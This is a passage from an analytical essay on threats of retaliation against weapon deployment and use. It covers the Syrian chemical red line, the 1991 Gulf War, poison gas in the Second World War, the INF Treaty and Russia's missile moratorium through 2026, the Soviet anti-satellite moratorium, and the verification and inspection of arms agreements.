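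### Syria, 2012 to 2018

The American red line in Syria is the best-known recent case of a leader who hesitated to carry out his threat, though it concerned the use of chemical weapons more than their deployment. On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama told reporters that moving or using "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" would cross a red line and change his calculations. He did not say how many weapons he meant or what he would do. In June 2013 his government concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale and promised more support to the rebels.

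On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were lower. Obama prepared to strike, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August he announced that he would first ask Congress for approval. Polls showed that more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, and he seemed likely to lose the vote.

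On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea the same day. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan within a week. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and by the end of June 2014 ships had carried away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

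Obama's red line had failed to prevent the attack, but the threat that followed achieved more than the proposed strikes could have, because bombing would not have removed the chemical stockpile. Assad could not be sure that Congress would refuse, and Russia wanted to keep the United States from attacking its ally. The offer also came with a clear assurance that Syria could avoid the strikes by complying. Critics accused Obama for years of breaking his word, but most voters had not wanted him to keep it, which fits Snyder and Borghard's finding about publics that oppose the use of force.

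The disarmament was incomplete. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and from 2014 government forces dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical with many lawful uses. On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. President Donald Trump responded within days by ordering a strike with 59 cruise missiles on a Syrian air base. A year later a chlorine attack on Douma killed more than 40 people, and the United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

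The 2017 strike showed that the United States was now willing to retaliate, but it did not prevent the attack on Douma. A plausible reason is that q had risen while C, the loss from retaliation, had stayed small. A damaged air base is a minor loss to a government fighting for survival if gas helps it take a town. No attack of comparable size followed the 2018 strikes, but by then Assad's forces had recaptured all of Ghouta and had less use for chemical weapons. The American government accused them of another chlorine attack in May 2019.

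### Iraq in 1991 and the commitment trap

A leader who makes a threat more believable also makes it harder to abandon, which Sagan calls the commitment trap. When Norland's prime minister made her promise on television, she gave herself a reason to close the ports. If Vesk lays the devices anyway, she accepts a loss of 12 that she would otherwise have avoided.

Sagan wrote about the American policy of calculated ambiguity, under which officials hinted that the United States might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, but declined to say whether it would. He accepts that such hints can deter, but objects that they also make a president more likely to use nuclear weapons if deterrence fails. Suppose that without the hints, an enemy has a 20% chance of using chemical weapons, and the president then has a 10% chance of answering with nuclear ones. The overall chance of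 nuclear use is 2%. If the hints halve the chance of a chemical attack to 10%, but raise the chance of a nuclear answer to 60% because the president's reputation is now at stake, the overall chance of nuclear use triples to 6%.

Supporters of the policy pointed to the 1991 Gulf War. In a letter dated 9 January, President George Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. Bush had already decided not to use nuclear weapons, even in reply to a chemical attack, but his secretary of state, James Baker, gave Iraq's foreign minister the impression that the United States might. A special Iraqi missile unit had 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads, and Iraq did not use them. The head of Iraqi military intelligence later said that Saddam had been convinced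 the Americans would answer with nuclear weapons.

Sagan gives several reasons to doubt this testimony. It suited Saddam to appear as the victim of nuclear threats, and to tell his commanders that he had spared Iraq a nuclear attack when he may have been afraid of losing power. Baker had also said plainly that the United States would remove the regime if it used such weapons, and that threat may have been what deterred Saddam. Finally, Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields, two of the three acts the letter forbade. This last point is only suggestive, because Saddam may have expected a much harsher response to poison gas than to burning oil wells.

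Bush avoided committing himself to nuclear retaliation by staying vague, but he and Baker later revealed in their memoirs that they had ruled it out. Sagan argues that a future president who wants a similar hint to work will have to speak more plainly, which will make it harder to back out. Subordinates can also make it harder for a president to back out. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, which went well beyond the official policy.

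A rival can believe a threat and still not obey it. It may already have made its decision, as Khrushchev had, or may keep its attack small to try to stay below the threshold for retaliation. It may expect to remain anonymous, or try to blame somebody else. The threat can also cause the attack it was meant to prevent. Saddam seems to have authorized his missile unit to fire if a nuclear weapon destroyed Baghdad. On 28 January 1991 American bombs set off an ammunition store near Basra in an explosion so large that the Soviet Union and Israel both asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer with orders to retaliate could have mistaken such an explosion for a nuclear attack.

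### The case for ambiguity

Even so, governments mostly prefer vague threats. A study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, cited by Snyder and Borghard, found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders learn about their opponent during a crisis, so committing to a position at the start would lead them into more unnecessary wars. William Cohen, an American defence secretary, also argued that ambiguity deters because it leaves an enemy unsure of the response.

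Sagan replies that a vague hint strengthens deterrence only to the extent that the rival thinks the president would feel obliged to act on it, and that it creates the commitment trap to the same extent. He proposes a clear promise of devastating conventional retaliation instead, and admits that this would give up some deterrence. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), he still argues for replacing calculated ambiguity.

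Pollpeter, Barrett and Herlevi write in a 2025 report for CNA, an American research organization, that neither the United States nor China has made clear whether it would physically attack satellites. They say this vagueness makes it hard for either country to send a clear signal and could lead to unintended escalation. They suggest that a declared promise to retaliate for attacks on missile-warning satellites might help, because China may not realize how sensitive these satellites are.

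A vague trigger weakens a threat, as it did when Norland spoke only of "hostile equipment", but a vague response gives the threatening government some freedom while the rival still knows what would provoke it. Bush's letter combined clear triggers with a vague response, which is probably the best form of ambiguity, though the rival may still conclude that no response is coming. The safest threat is one that the government would be content to carry out anyway. Against a weapon that has hurt nobody, this is likely to be a modest penalty, which will deter only a rival with a modest gain from deploying.

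### Judging deterrence from the record

Cuba and Syria are famous because deterrence failed there. When deterrence succeeds, the rival doesn't act, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the rival ever meant to.

Suppose 100 governments are threatened with retaliation if they deploy a weapon. Thirty never wanted it, 50 want it but hold back because of the threat, and 20 deploy it anyway. The threat stopped 50 of the 70 governments that wanted the weapon, but outsiders can't distinguish those 50 from the 30 that never wanted it. A historian who studies only the resulting crises would count 20 failures and no successes, while an official who counts every government without the weapon as a success would claim 80.

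Comparing rivals that received threats with rivals that did not can mislead, because governments threaten the rivals they think most likely to deploy. Deployments may therefore be more common among threatened rivals even if every threat made deployment less likely. The record of audience costs is also biased, as Duck of Minerva notes, because leaders avoid the costliest bluffs. Takei and colleagues add that studies of past crises will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of audience costs, which weakens Snyder and Borghard's negative finding but does not refute it. Experimenters avoid the problem by assigning threats at random, but their respondents judge an imaginary country and have nothing at stake.

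The recordings of Kennedy's meetings cover a single case, so they show that a president can feel bound by his own warning but not how often this happens. To learn whether a threat prevented a deployment, a historian would need records of a government that wanted to deploy a weapon and decided not to because of a rival's threat. Iraqi officials' accounts of 1991 come close to this for the use of chemical weapons, but the officials gave them after the war, when they had reasons to misrepresent what happened.

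## Threatening to deploy the same weapon in return

When a rival deploys a new weapon, a government often wants the same weapon for itself, so a threat to match the deployment is easier to believe than most. Closing the ports would have left Norland worse off by 12. Suppose it threatens instead to lay its own devices beside Vesk's cables. Making and laying them would cost 6, but being able to cut Vesk's cables in return would be worth 10, because Vesk would then hesitate to cut Norland's. Norland would gain 4 by carrying out the threat, so Vesk should believe it.

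Responding in kind is also proportionate, so onlookers are unlikely to regard a government as the aggressor for deploying what its rival already has. It is usually legal too, since states can normally deploy any weapon that another state may lawfully deploy. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right, when they joined, to use gas against an enemy that used it first. Matching a rival's nuclear weapon in orbit would be illegal, however, because the Outer Space Treaty forbids every member to place one there. A government that responds in kind also doesn't have to persuade other countries to join in sanctions, although it may need allies to host its missiles.

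However, matching only hurts a rival that is vulnerable to the same weapon. If Vesk sends its messages by satellite, it loses little when Norland lays devices beside its cables. In terms of the single decision, q is high but C is small. If Norland has not yet designed its devices, Vesk will also be the only country with the weapon for several years.

A state's desire for the weapon makes its threat to deploy in return believable, but can also weaken its assurance that it won't deploy if its rival doesn't. If Norland wants the devices whatever Vesk does, Vesk expects to face them anyway and gains nothing by holding back. A threat to match works best for a state that wants the weapon only if its rival has it, which may be hard for the state to prove.

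If the threat fails, there are two dangerous deployments instead of one. Suppose each country's devices have a 2% chance per year of cutting a cable through a fault or an unauthorized order. Norland's response raises the yearly chance of such a cut from 2% to almost 4%. In a crisis, each navy would also have a reason to cut cables first, before the other side could find and remove its own devices.

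### Poison gas in the Second World War

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but none used it against the others in battle on any significant scale. (Germany murdered millions of prisoners with gas in its camps.) British and American leaders had publicly promised to retaliate in kind.

On 9 April 1942, according to the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill told Joseph Stalin by telegram that he would issue a warning at the beginning of May. *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War* (Churchill, 1942) covered all four parts of a retaliation commitment. The trigger was the unprovoked use of gas against Russia, which Britain would treat as an attack on itself. The response was gas warfare "on the largest possible scale" against military objectives in Germany. The government would act once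 it was satisfied that Hitler had used gas against Russia, and it would not use gas unless Germany did so first.

John Tinker wrote to Churchill that week to recommend answering gas with explosives instead. But a government can only threaten to use force it is holding back, and Britain was already dropping as many explosives on Germany as it could, so the threat would have added little. Berlin answered with its own threat, saying it would soon appear who would "suffer terrible consequences", the Wairarapa Times-Age reported in *BLUSTER IN BERLIN* (1942).

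Britain renewed its warning in April 1943. Dunn (1943), in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, recorded that President Franklin Roosevelt saw no useful purpose in issuing one of his own. Roosevelt changed his mind within six weeks. In June he said there was evidence that the Axis was preparing to use gas, and he promised immediate retaliation if the Axis used it against any of the Allies, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *GAS ATTACKS* (1943).

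Countries that could not retaliate had no such protection. Italian aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, and Ethiopia had no gas and almost no air force. Japan began using chemical weapons in China in 1937. Roosevelt (1942) warned in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942* that if Japan persisted, the United States would regard this as an attack on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure". Japan continued, according to *This Day In History*, and the United States did not retaliate. Roosevelt was trying to compel Japan to stop something it had been doing for five years, at a time when American bombers could not regularly reach Japan.

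Other explanations fit this record, even though it looks like strong evidence for deterrence. The simplest is that armies were not ready for gas and did not much want to use it. Gas slows an attacker who has to cross contaminated ground, and it drifts with the wind. The German army relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, which are hard to protect from gas, and Germany never had enough good masks for its civilians.

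In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the limits that Britain and Germany placed on submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of civilians and use of gas at the start of the Second World War. Each side could retaliate if the other broke a limit, but only the limit on gas lasted. Legro attributes the difference to organizational culture, meaning how each service preferred to fight. The German navy wanted to sink merchant ships without warning, and the Royal Air Force believed in strategic bombing, but no powerful service on either side had built its plans around gas.

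Churchill's broadcast supports part of this argument. He recalled Hitler's boast that Germany would drop ten or even a hundred tons of bombs on Britain for every ton Britain dropped, and mentioned a new threat against British cathedrals and historic monuments. He answered by promising more raids. The threat to retaliate in kind did not restrain a government that believed in bombing and could by then drop many more bombs than Germany.

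Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that governments had come to treat gas as illegitimate in a way that other cruel weapons were not. The taboo helps to explain why the United States did not use gas against Japanese island garrisons late in the war, when Japan could have done little to retaliate. Price also suggests that Europeans thought of the ban as a rule for wars between "civilized" nations, which would explain Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia as well as deterrence does. However, the taboo had little influence on Churchill. His government planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed in Britain in 1940, and in July 1944 he asked his military chiefs to study using it against Germany. They advised against it largely for practical reasons, including the risk of German retaliation.

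Fear of Allied nerve agents, which did not exist, may also have deterred Germany. German chemists had discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin shortly before the war, and these were far deadlier than anything in Allied stocks. Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped to run the programme, later testified that when Hitler asked about them in 1943, he replied that the Allies could probably make them too. If the testimony is accurate, Hitler greatly overestimated C, and Allied secrecy contributed to the error because Allied scientists' silence about such compounds looked like concealment.

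These explanations are more compatible than the debate between them suggests. Military habits kept the expected benefit of using gas low, the taboo made using it politically damaging, and the fear of retaliation deterred governments further. That fear probably mattered most from 1943, when Allied bombers could have covered German cities with gas. Since no army badly wanted to use gas, a threat did not have to be very strong to prevent its use. This success is therefore weak evidence that threats would work against weapons that governments are eager to have.

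It is also evidence about the use of weapons, not their deployment. Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt asked Germany to give up its stocks, and both had to keep gas nearby to be able to retaliate as promised. In December 1943 the American ship *John Harvey* was in the Italian port of Bari with a secret cargo of mustard gas bombs, in case Germany used gas first. German aircraft sank it in an ordinary raid. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen and killed over 80, and it harmed an unknown number of townspeople.

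### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could reach any city in western Europe. NATO responded on 12 December 1979 with what is usually called the dual-track decision. The alliance would station 572 American missiles in Europe, and in the meantime the United States would negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. NATO (1979) specified 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, each with a single warhead, and promised to withdraw 1,000 other American warheads from Europe.

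The decision differed from a pure threat to match in two ways. SS-20s were already in place, so NATO was trying to compel the Soviet Union to remove or limit them. NATO also had other reasons to want new missiles of its own. In its communiqué, it complained that its existing weapons were ageing and that it had no long-range, land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. A Soviet reader could reasonably have doubted that NATO would give up the whole deployment in exchange for limits on the SS-20.

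There was also reason to doubt that the missiles would be deployed, because five governments had to accept them on their soil. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against them in Bonn, London, Rome and other cities, and the Dutch government put off its decision until 1985. Soviet leaders had reason to hope that Western voters would cancel the deployment without any concession from Moscow.

Formal talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, which already numbered in the hundreds. The following summer the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the Swiss mountains. Each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected the compromise.

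The first American missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany in November 1983, about seven years after the first SS-20s entered service. The Soviet Union responded by walking out of the talks and announcing that it would move shorter-range nuclear missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. A Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, which left Soviet leaders hardly any time to check a warning of attack.

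The talks resumed in March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In February 1987 he agreed to settle the issue of these missiles separately from his objections to Reagan's missile defence programme. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two leaders signed that December, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under mutual inspection, as ExchangeMonitor's *Russia exits nuclear treaty with U.S* (2025) notes. About two-thirds of the missiles were Soviet.

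NATO's missiles gave Reagan something to trade for the SS-20s, but he also needed a Soviet leader who wanted a deal. The Soviet Union refused his terms in 1981 and again when the missiles arrived. It accepted something close to them only under a new leader, Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. Gorbachev would have had less reason to scrap the SS-20s if NATO had deployed nothing, because the United States would have had no similar missiles to give up in return. The remembrance network ENRS gives the missiles too much credit when it calls the dual-track decision "the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union's superpower status".

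### Russia's promise not to deploy first

The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew because Russia had built a missile, the 9M729, that violated it. President Vladimir Putin then promised not to put such missiles in "any given region" until American ones appeared there. This was a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that holds only while others do the same, and it implied a threat to deploy the missiles if the United States did so first.

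The United States and its allies rejected Russia's proposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles almost at once because Russia already had the 9M729 missile in service (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). American officials had told allies that Russia had four battalions equipped with it. In October 2020 Putin offered inspections to show that none of the missiles were in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return he wanted inspections of American missile defence launchers in Poland and Romania. The United States later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but left the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

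No American missiles of this class were in Europe or Asia during those first years, but this is weak evidence that the Russian threat worked, because the US Army received its first launchers only at the end of 2022. It took the new system, called Typhon, to the Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there. Typhon can fire the Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range of about 1,600 kilometres. A US general said in October 2026 that the system had been in the Philippines for over 30 consecutive months, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Typhon Passes Two and a Half Years in Philippine Inventory*.

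Under Putin's original wording, launchers in the Philippines would have released Russia from its promise only in that part of Asia. But the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told the state news agency TASS that American missiles "in any region of the world" would end the moratorium. Three months later, the United States and Germany announced a plan to station Typhon in Germany from 2026, and Putin warned that Russia would consider itself free to deploy if they carried it out.

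Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. In a statement quoted by The Hill, its foreign ministry said that the West had ignored repeated warnings and was deploying such missiles in Europe and Asia. Ryabkov said that Russia had to use such methods "to cool down overheated heads in some NATO capitals", according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium*.

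Russia was already preparing to deploy a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, while it still professed restraint. It had fired the missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. On 1 August 2025, three days before the foreign ministry's statement, Putin said that mass production had begun, and the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, said that preparations to host the missile would be complete that year. The American launchers may have hastened the decision, but this sequence suggests that Russia was not simply reacting to them.

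Lukashenko said the Oreshnik missile entered combat duty in Belarus on 17 December 2025. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) used satellite images to place it at a disused airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. Lewis and colleagues estimated the missile's range at about 3,500 kilometres and its payload at up to six nuclear warheads. Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026) cites an estimate of up to ten launchers, though Lukashenko has given no number. In September 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence chief identified the unit as Russia's 101st Missile Brigade, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*.

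The United States has meanwhile expanded its own deployments in Asia. It brought Typhon to a Japanese air base in June 2026 for two exercises. On 3 September Russia demanded its removal, as The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026) reported, but Japan said the launchers would be stored at an American base elsewhere in the country. Japan does not call this a permanent deployment. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost*, calls it a way to deploy without announcing a deployment. The newspaper is an interested party, but a launcher that arrives for an exercise and stays for years is a poor trigger for retaliation, because nobody can name the day it was deployed.

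Russia also could not have prevented these deployments by restraining itself. The American army developed its new long-range weapons largely in response to China's missiles, according to Military Times' *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (2026). China never belonged to the INF Treaty and had made no matching promise. A state that threatens to respond in kind assumes that it is the reason for its rival's deployments, and in Asia that was mostly untrue.

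Germany is better evidence that the Russian threat worked. In May 2026 the Trump administration shelved the plan to station Typhon there. *US likely to cancel missile deal with Germany* (Şimşek, 2026) cites a Politico report that American officials feared Russian retaliation. The United States was also short of missiles after the war with Iran, and Trump had quarrelled with Chancellor Friedrich Merz over that war, so it is unclear how much the fear of Russia contributed. Russia had ended its moratorium nine months earlier, so if the fear did contribute, the officials must have had in mind some retaliation other than ending the moratorium.

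Two months later Germany agreed to buy its own Tomahawks and Typhon launchers, as Military Times' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reported. The first may not arrive until 2031, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). Russia may therefore have avoided an American battalion in 2026 but may face German long-range missiles in the 2030s. A dozen European countries, including Germany, also plan to spend about $50 billion over ten years on long-range weapons of their own.

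Russia can no longer threaten to end its restraint, because it has already done so. In September 2026 its foreign ministry warned that American missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would destroy the basis for talks on strategic stability, according to Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026). On 10 November, Москва 24's *Европа может вернуться к переговорам с Россией по неразмещению ракет* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Europe might return to negotiations with Russia on not deploying missiles.

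### The Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite weapons

The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had made a similar promise about space in August 1983. He told visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet Union had by then tested an interceptor about twenty times. The interceptor went into orbit on a rocket, approached its target and exploded beside it.

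The United States had retired its only anti-satellite system in 1975 and was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch. Reagan's officials objected that a moratorium would leave only the Soviet Union with a tested weapon. The wording was also awkward, because the American missile would be kept on an airfield and fly through space for a few minutes. It was debatable whether that would ever make it a weapon "in" space.

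On 13 September 1985 an F-15 fired the missile at an old American research satellite, Solwind, and destroyed it about 550 kilometres above the Earth. Soviet officials had warned that such a test would free them from their promise, but the Soviet Union did not resume testing its interceptor, which it had last launched in 1982.

In December 1985 the US Congress banned further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union did not test. Opponents of the missile could cite Soviet restraint as a reason to stop, which they could not have done if the Soviet Union had retaliated. Congress renewed the ban, the missile's costs rose, and the Air Force cancelled it in 1988. Soviet restraint was only partial, though. The interceptor stayed in service on the ground, and in 1987 the Soviet Union launched a prototype for an orbital laser station, but the prototype failed to reach orbit.

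The two countries had no treaty on the subject, and their restraint depended on the politics of the moment. It did not cover other countries. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007, and the United States, India and Russia have each done the same since.

### Prevention, reversal and matching

| Case | What the threat was meant to achieve | What happened |
|---|---|---|
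| Gas in Europe, 1942–45 | Prevent use | Neither side used it on any scale; both kept large stocks |
| Japanese gas in China, 1942 | Stop use already under way | Use continued; the United States did not retaliate |
| SS-20 missiles, 1979–87 | Limit or reverse a deployment | NATO matched it in 1983; a treaty removed both sides' missiles |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019–25 | Prevent a deployment | The United States deployed in Asia and Russia in Belarus |
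| Soviet anti-satellite moratorium, 1983 | Prevent a deployment | The United States tested in 1985 and cancelled the weapon in 1988; the Soviet Union did not resume its tests |

None of these threats clearly prevented a first deployment. The best result was in Europe during the Second World War, but it concerned the use of a weapon the armies did not much want. The most complete reversal took eight years from NATO's decision to the treaty, and both sides had missiles in Europe for four of those years. The table omits any government that quietly gave up a weapon because it feared others would copy it, so the method may work more often than these cases suggest.

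The Soviet and Russian promises not to deploy first both came from a government that already had the weapon, or something close to it. So did Leonid Brezhnev's 1982 offer to freeze the number of SS-20s in Europe. Each offer looked to the other side like an attempt to keep an advantage. Such a promise is more persuasive from a state that is ahead in development but has deployed nothing, because that state is giving something up.

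Roosevelt in 1942 and the Soviet leaders in 1985 both held back after a rival ignored their warnings. Japan kept using gas, but Soviet restraint strengthened the American opponents of the anti-satellite missile. If the Soviet Union had resumed testing at once, as the grim strategy requires, Congress would have had no reason to restrain the Air Force, and both countries would probably have had active programmes. A state can sometimes do better by waiting to see whether the other side's legislature will act, provided that it can tolerate being behind for a year or two. AI developers that promise restraint only while their rivals hold back have a harder choice, because matching is often the only penalty they can impose.

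## Detecting, attributing and verifying a deployment

Norland's weekly patrols found any device near its cables within days, and nobody doubted that it belonged to Vesk. Real governments find detection and attribution harder. They can watch a rival with their own satellites, aircraft and spies, or persuade it to accept inspections. Otherwise they have to investigate whose weapon it is after it has turned up or done damage. These methods differ in how often they miss a deployment and how often they lead to a false accusation, the two errors that weaken a threat to retaliate.

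### Intelligence, inspection and attribution

A state can gather intelligence without anyone's permission, so most retaliation commitments depend on it. It works well for large objects that take years to build. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a British naval assessment from 1932 that inspectors did not need to count warships because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Intelligence is much less reliable for anything that fits indoors, and can lead both to missed violations and to false accusations. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War, which made American analysts hard to reassure later. When they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still developing banned weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption, because they did not expect a country so good at hiding things to leave direct evidence. Iraq had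 suspended the programmes by 1996.

Inspections can reduce both errors, but they may reduce false accusations more. Suppose Norland's intelligence flags 90% of real deployments and 10% of harmless activities, and there is a one-in-ten chance that Vesk has deployed. Half of Norland's alarms will then be false. Now suppose Vesk lets inspectors visit after every alarm, and they confirm 90% of the real deployments but wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless activities. The chance of detecting a deployment drops from 90% to 81%, and the chance of a false accusation drops from 10% to 0.5%. The difference between these two chances, which determines how well a given threat deters, hardly changes. But about 95% of Norland's accusations are now correct, up from half. Its ministers therefore have less reason to hesitate before retaliating, which makes their threat more credible to Vesk.

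Inspections only work if the accusing government trusts the inspectors' reports. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, raised the possibility that if American inspectors found nothing wrong at a Soviet site, Washington would conclude that the Soviet Union had hidden the evidence.

Attribution after the fact allows investigators to take their time, but the weapon is already in place. Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors and illustrate them with cyber operations:

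- A false alarm is a perceived attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database, but the hackers were working for the party's own Michigan branch, which had hired them to run a test.
- A detection failure is an attack that the victim doesn't notice. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts and their own engineers.
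- Misidentification is blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Defense Department attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, before learning that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Misidentification does double damage, because the guilty party escapes and an innocent one may suffer in its place.

### Why states refuse inspectors

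Rivals seldom agree to inspections, despite their apparent usefulness. Coe and Vaynman explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see how best to attack the state they are inspecting.

In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another state watches it. They can make a deal in which the first state holds back and receives better terms in whatever they are quarrelling about. If it cheats, it spends k in each period and has a chance λ of completing the weapon. A completed weapon leaves it better off by G than it would be after the deal had collapsed. If the weapon is still incomplete, the other side discovers the work with probability τ. S is the total that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is therefore the largest reward that the watching state can offer for compliance.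 The first state will keep the deal if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k,

where δ is again the weight on the next period. The right-hand side is the expected gain from one period of cheating. The left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward, which a cheater forfeits if the other side discovers the work or if it completes the weapon and reveals it.

With δ = 0.9, S = 20, G = 100, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the watching state needs at least a 38% chance per period of discovering unfinished work. If the cheater could work twice as fast (λ = 0.2) and the other values stayed the same, the watching state would need at least a 93% chance.

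A state might reach 38% with its own intelligence, but it would probably need inspectors to reach 93%. The inspectors must also not learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose Norland has a 40% chance of discovering cheating on its own and needs 70%. Each day of inspections per month adds five percentage points, so it needs six days a month. But Vesk stores its cable-cutting devices in a port where it also keeps submarines, and with more than five days a month Norland would know enough about the submarines to profit from attacking them, so no schedule satisfies both countries. If Vesk moved most of the submarines elsewhere, so that ten days a month became safe, any schedule from six to ten days would work.

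If a state had no other secrets to protect, it would lose nothing by letting inspectors go everywhere, so some level of inspection would make a deal possible however strong the temptation to cheat. This assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain.

Iraq was in this position between its wars with the United States in 1991 and 2003. American officials wanted inspectors to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which concealed the banned programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The CIA was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying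 that the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide, but refusing an inspection is weak evidence of cheating when an innocent state would also have good reason to refuse.

Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could not have proved that Iraq was not arming. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors permanently watching every possible site could have satisfied the United States, and that the team that searched Iraq after the invasion managed this at modest cost. The comparison favors their argument, because that team worked after Iraq's government had fallen. Still, it shows that the obstacle before the war was more political than technical.

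States can resist inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France was counting on British help against Germany and might have lost confidence in that help if it had seen how weak British forces were.

A threat of force probably makes the trade-off worse. A government that knows a rival may bomb its weapons factories has one more reason not to show the rival where they are. The threatening state may then have to rely on its own intelligence, or choose a penalty such as trade sanctions, for which detailed knowledge of the factories is little use.

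### Which technologies are easy to check

The trade-off also depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, studied 24 weapons technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military versions of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely if the versions look alike, and they will see many secrets unrelated to the weapon if the technology is widely used.

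| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Intercontinental missiles since about 1970; early satellites | Warships; shorter-range missiles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Long-range rockets before 1970; nuclear technology | Satellites since about 1970; cyber tools; AI |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a dead zone for arms control. They found five technologies there, not counting AI, and the only agreement that limits any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the difficulty of checking compliance. Governments may also want to keep cyber weapons because they find them useful.

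A technology can become easier to verify over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets still stood on open pads, and the two countries were able to limit their missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described it. The two explanations are compatible, because the difference could help with verification only if the other country could see it.

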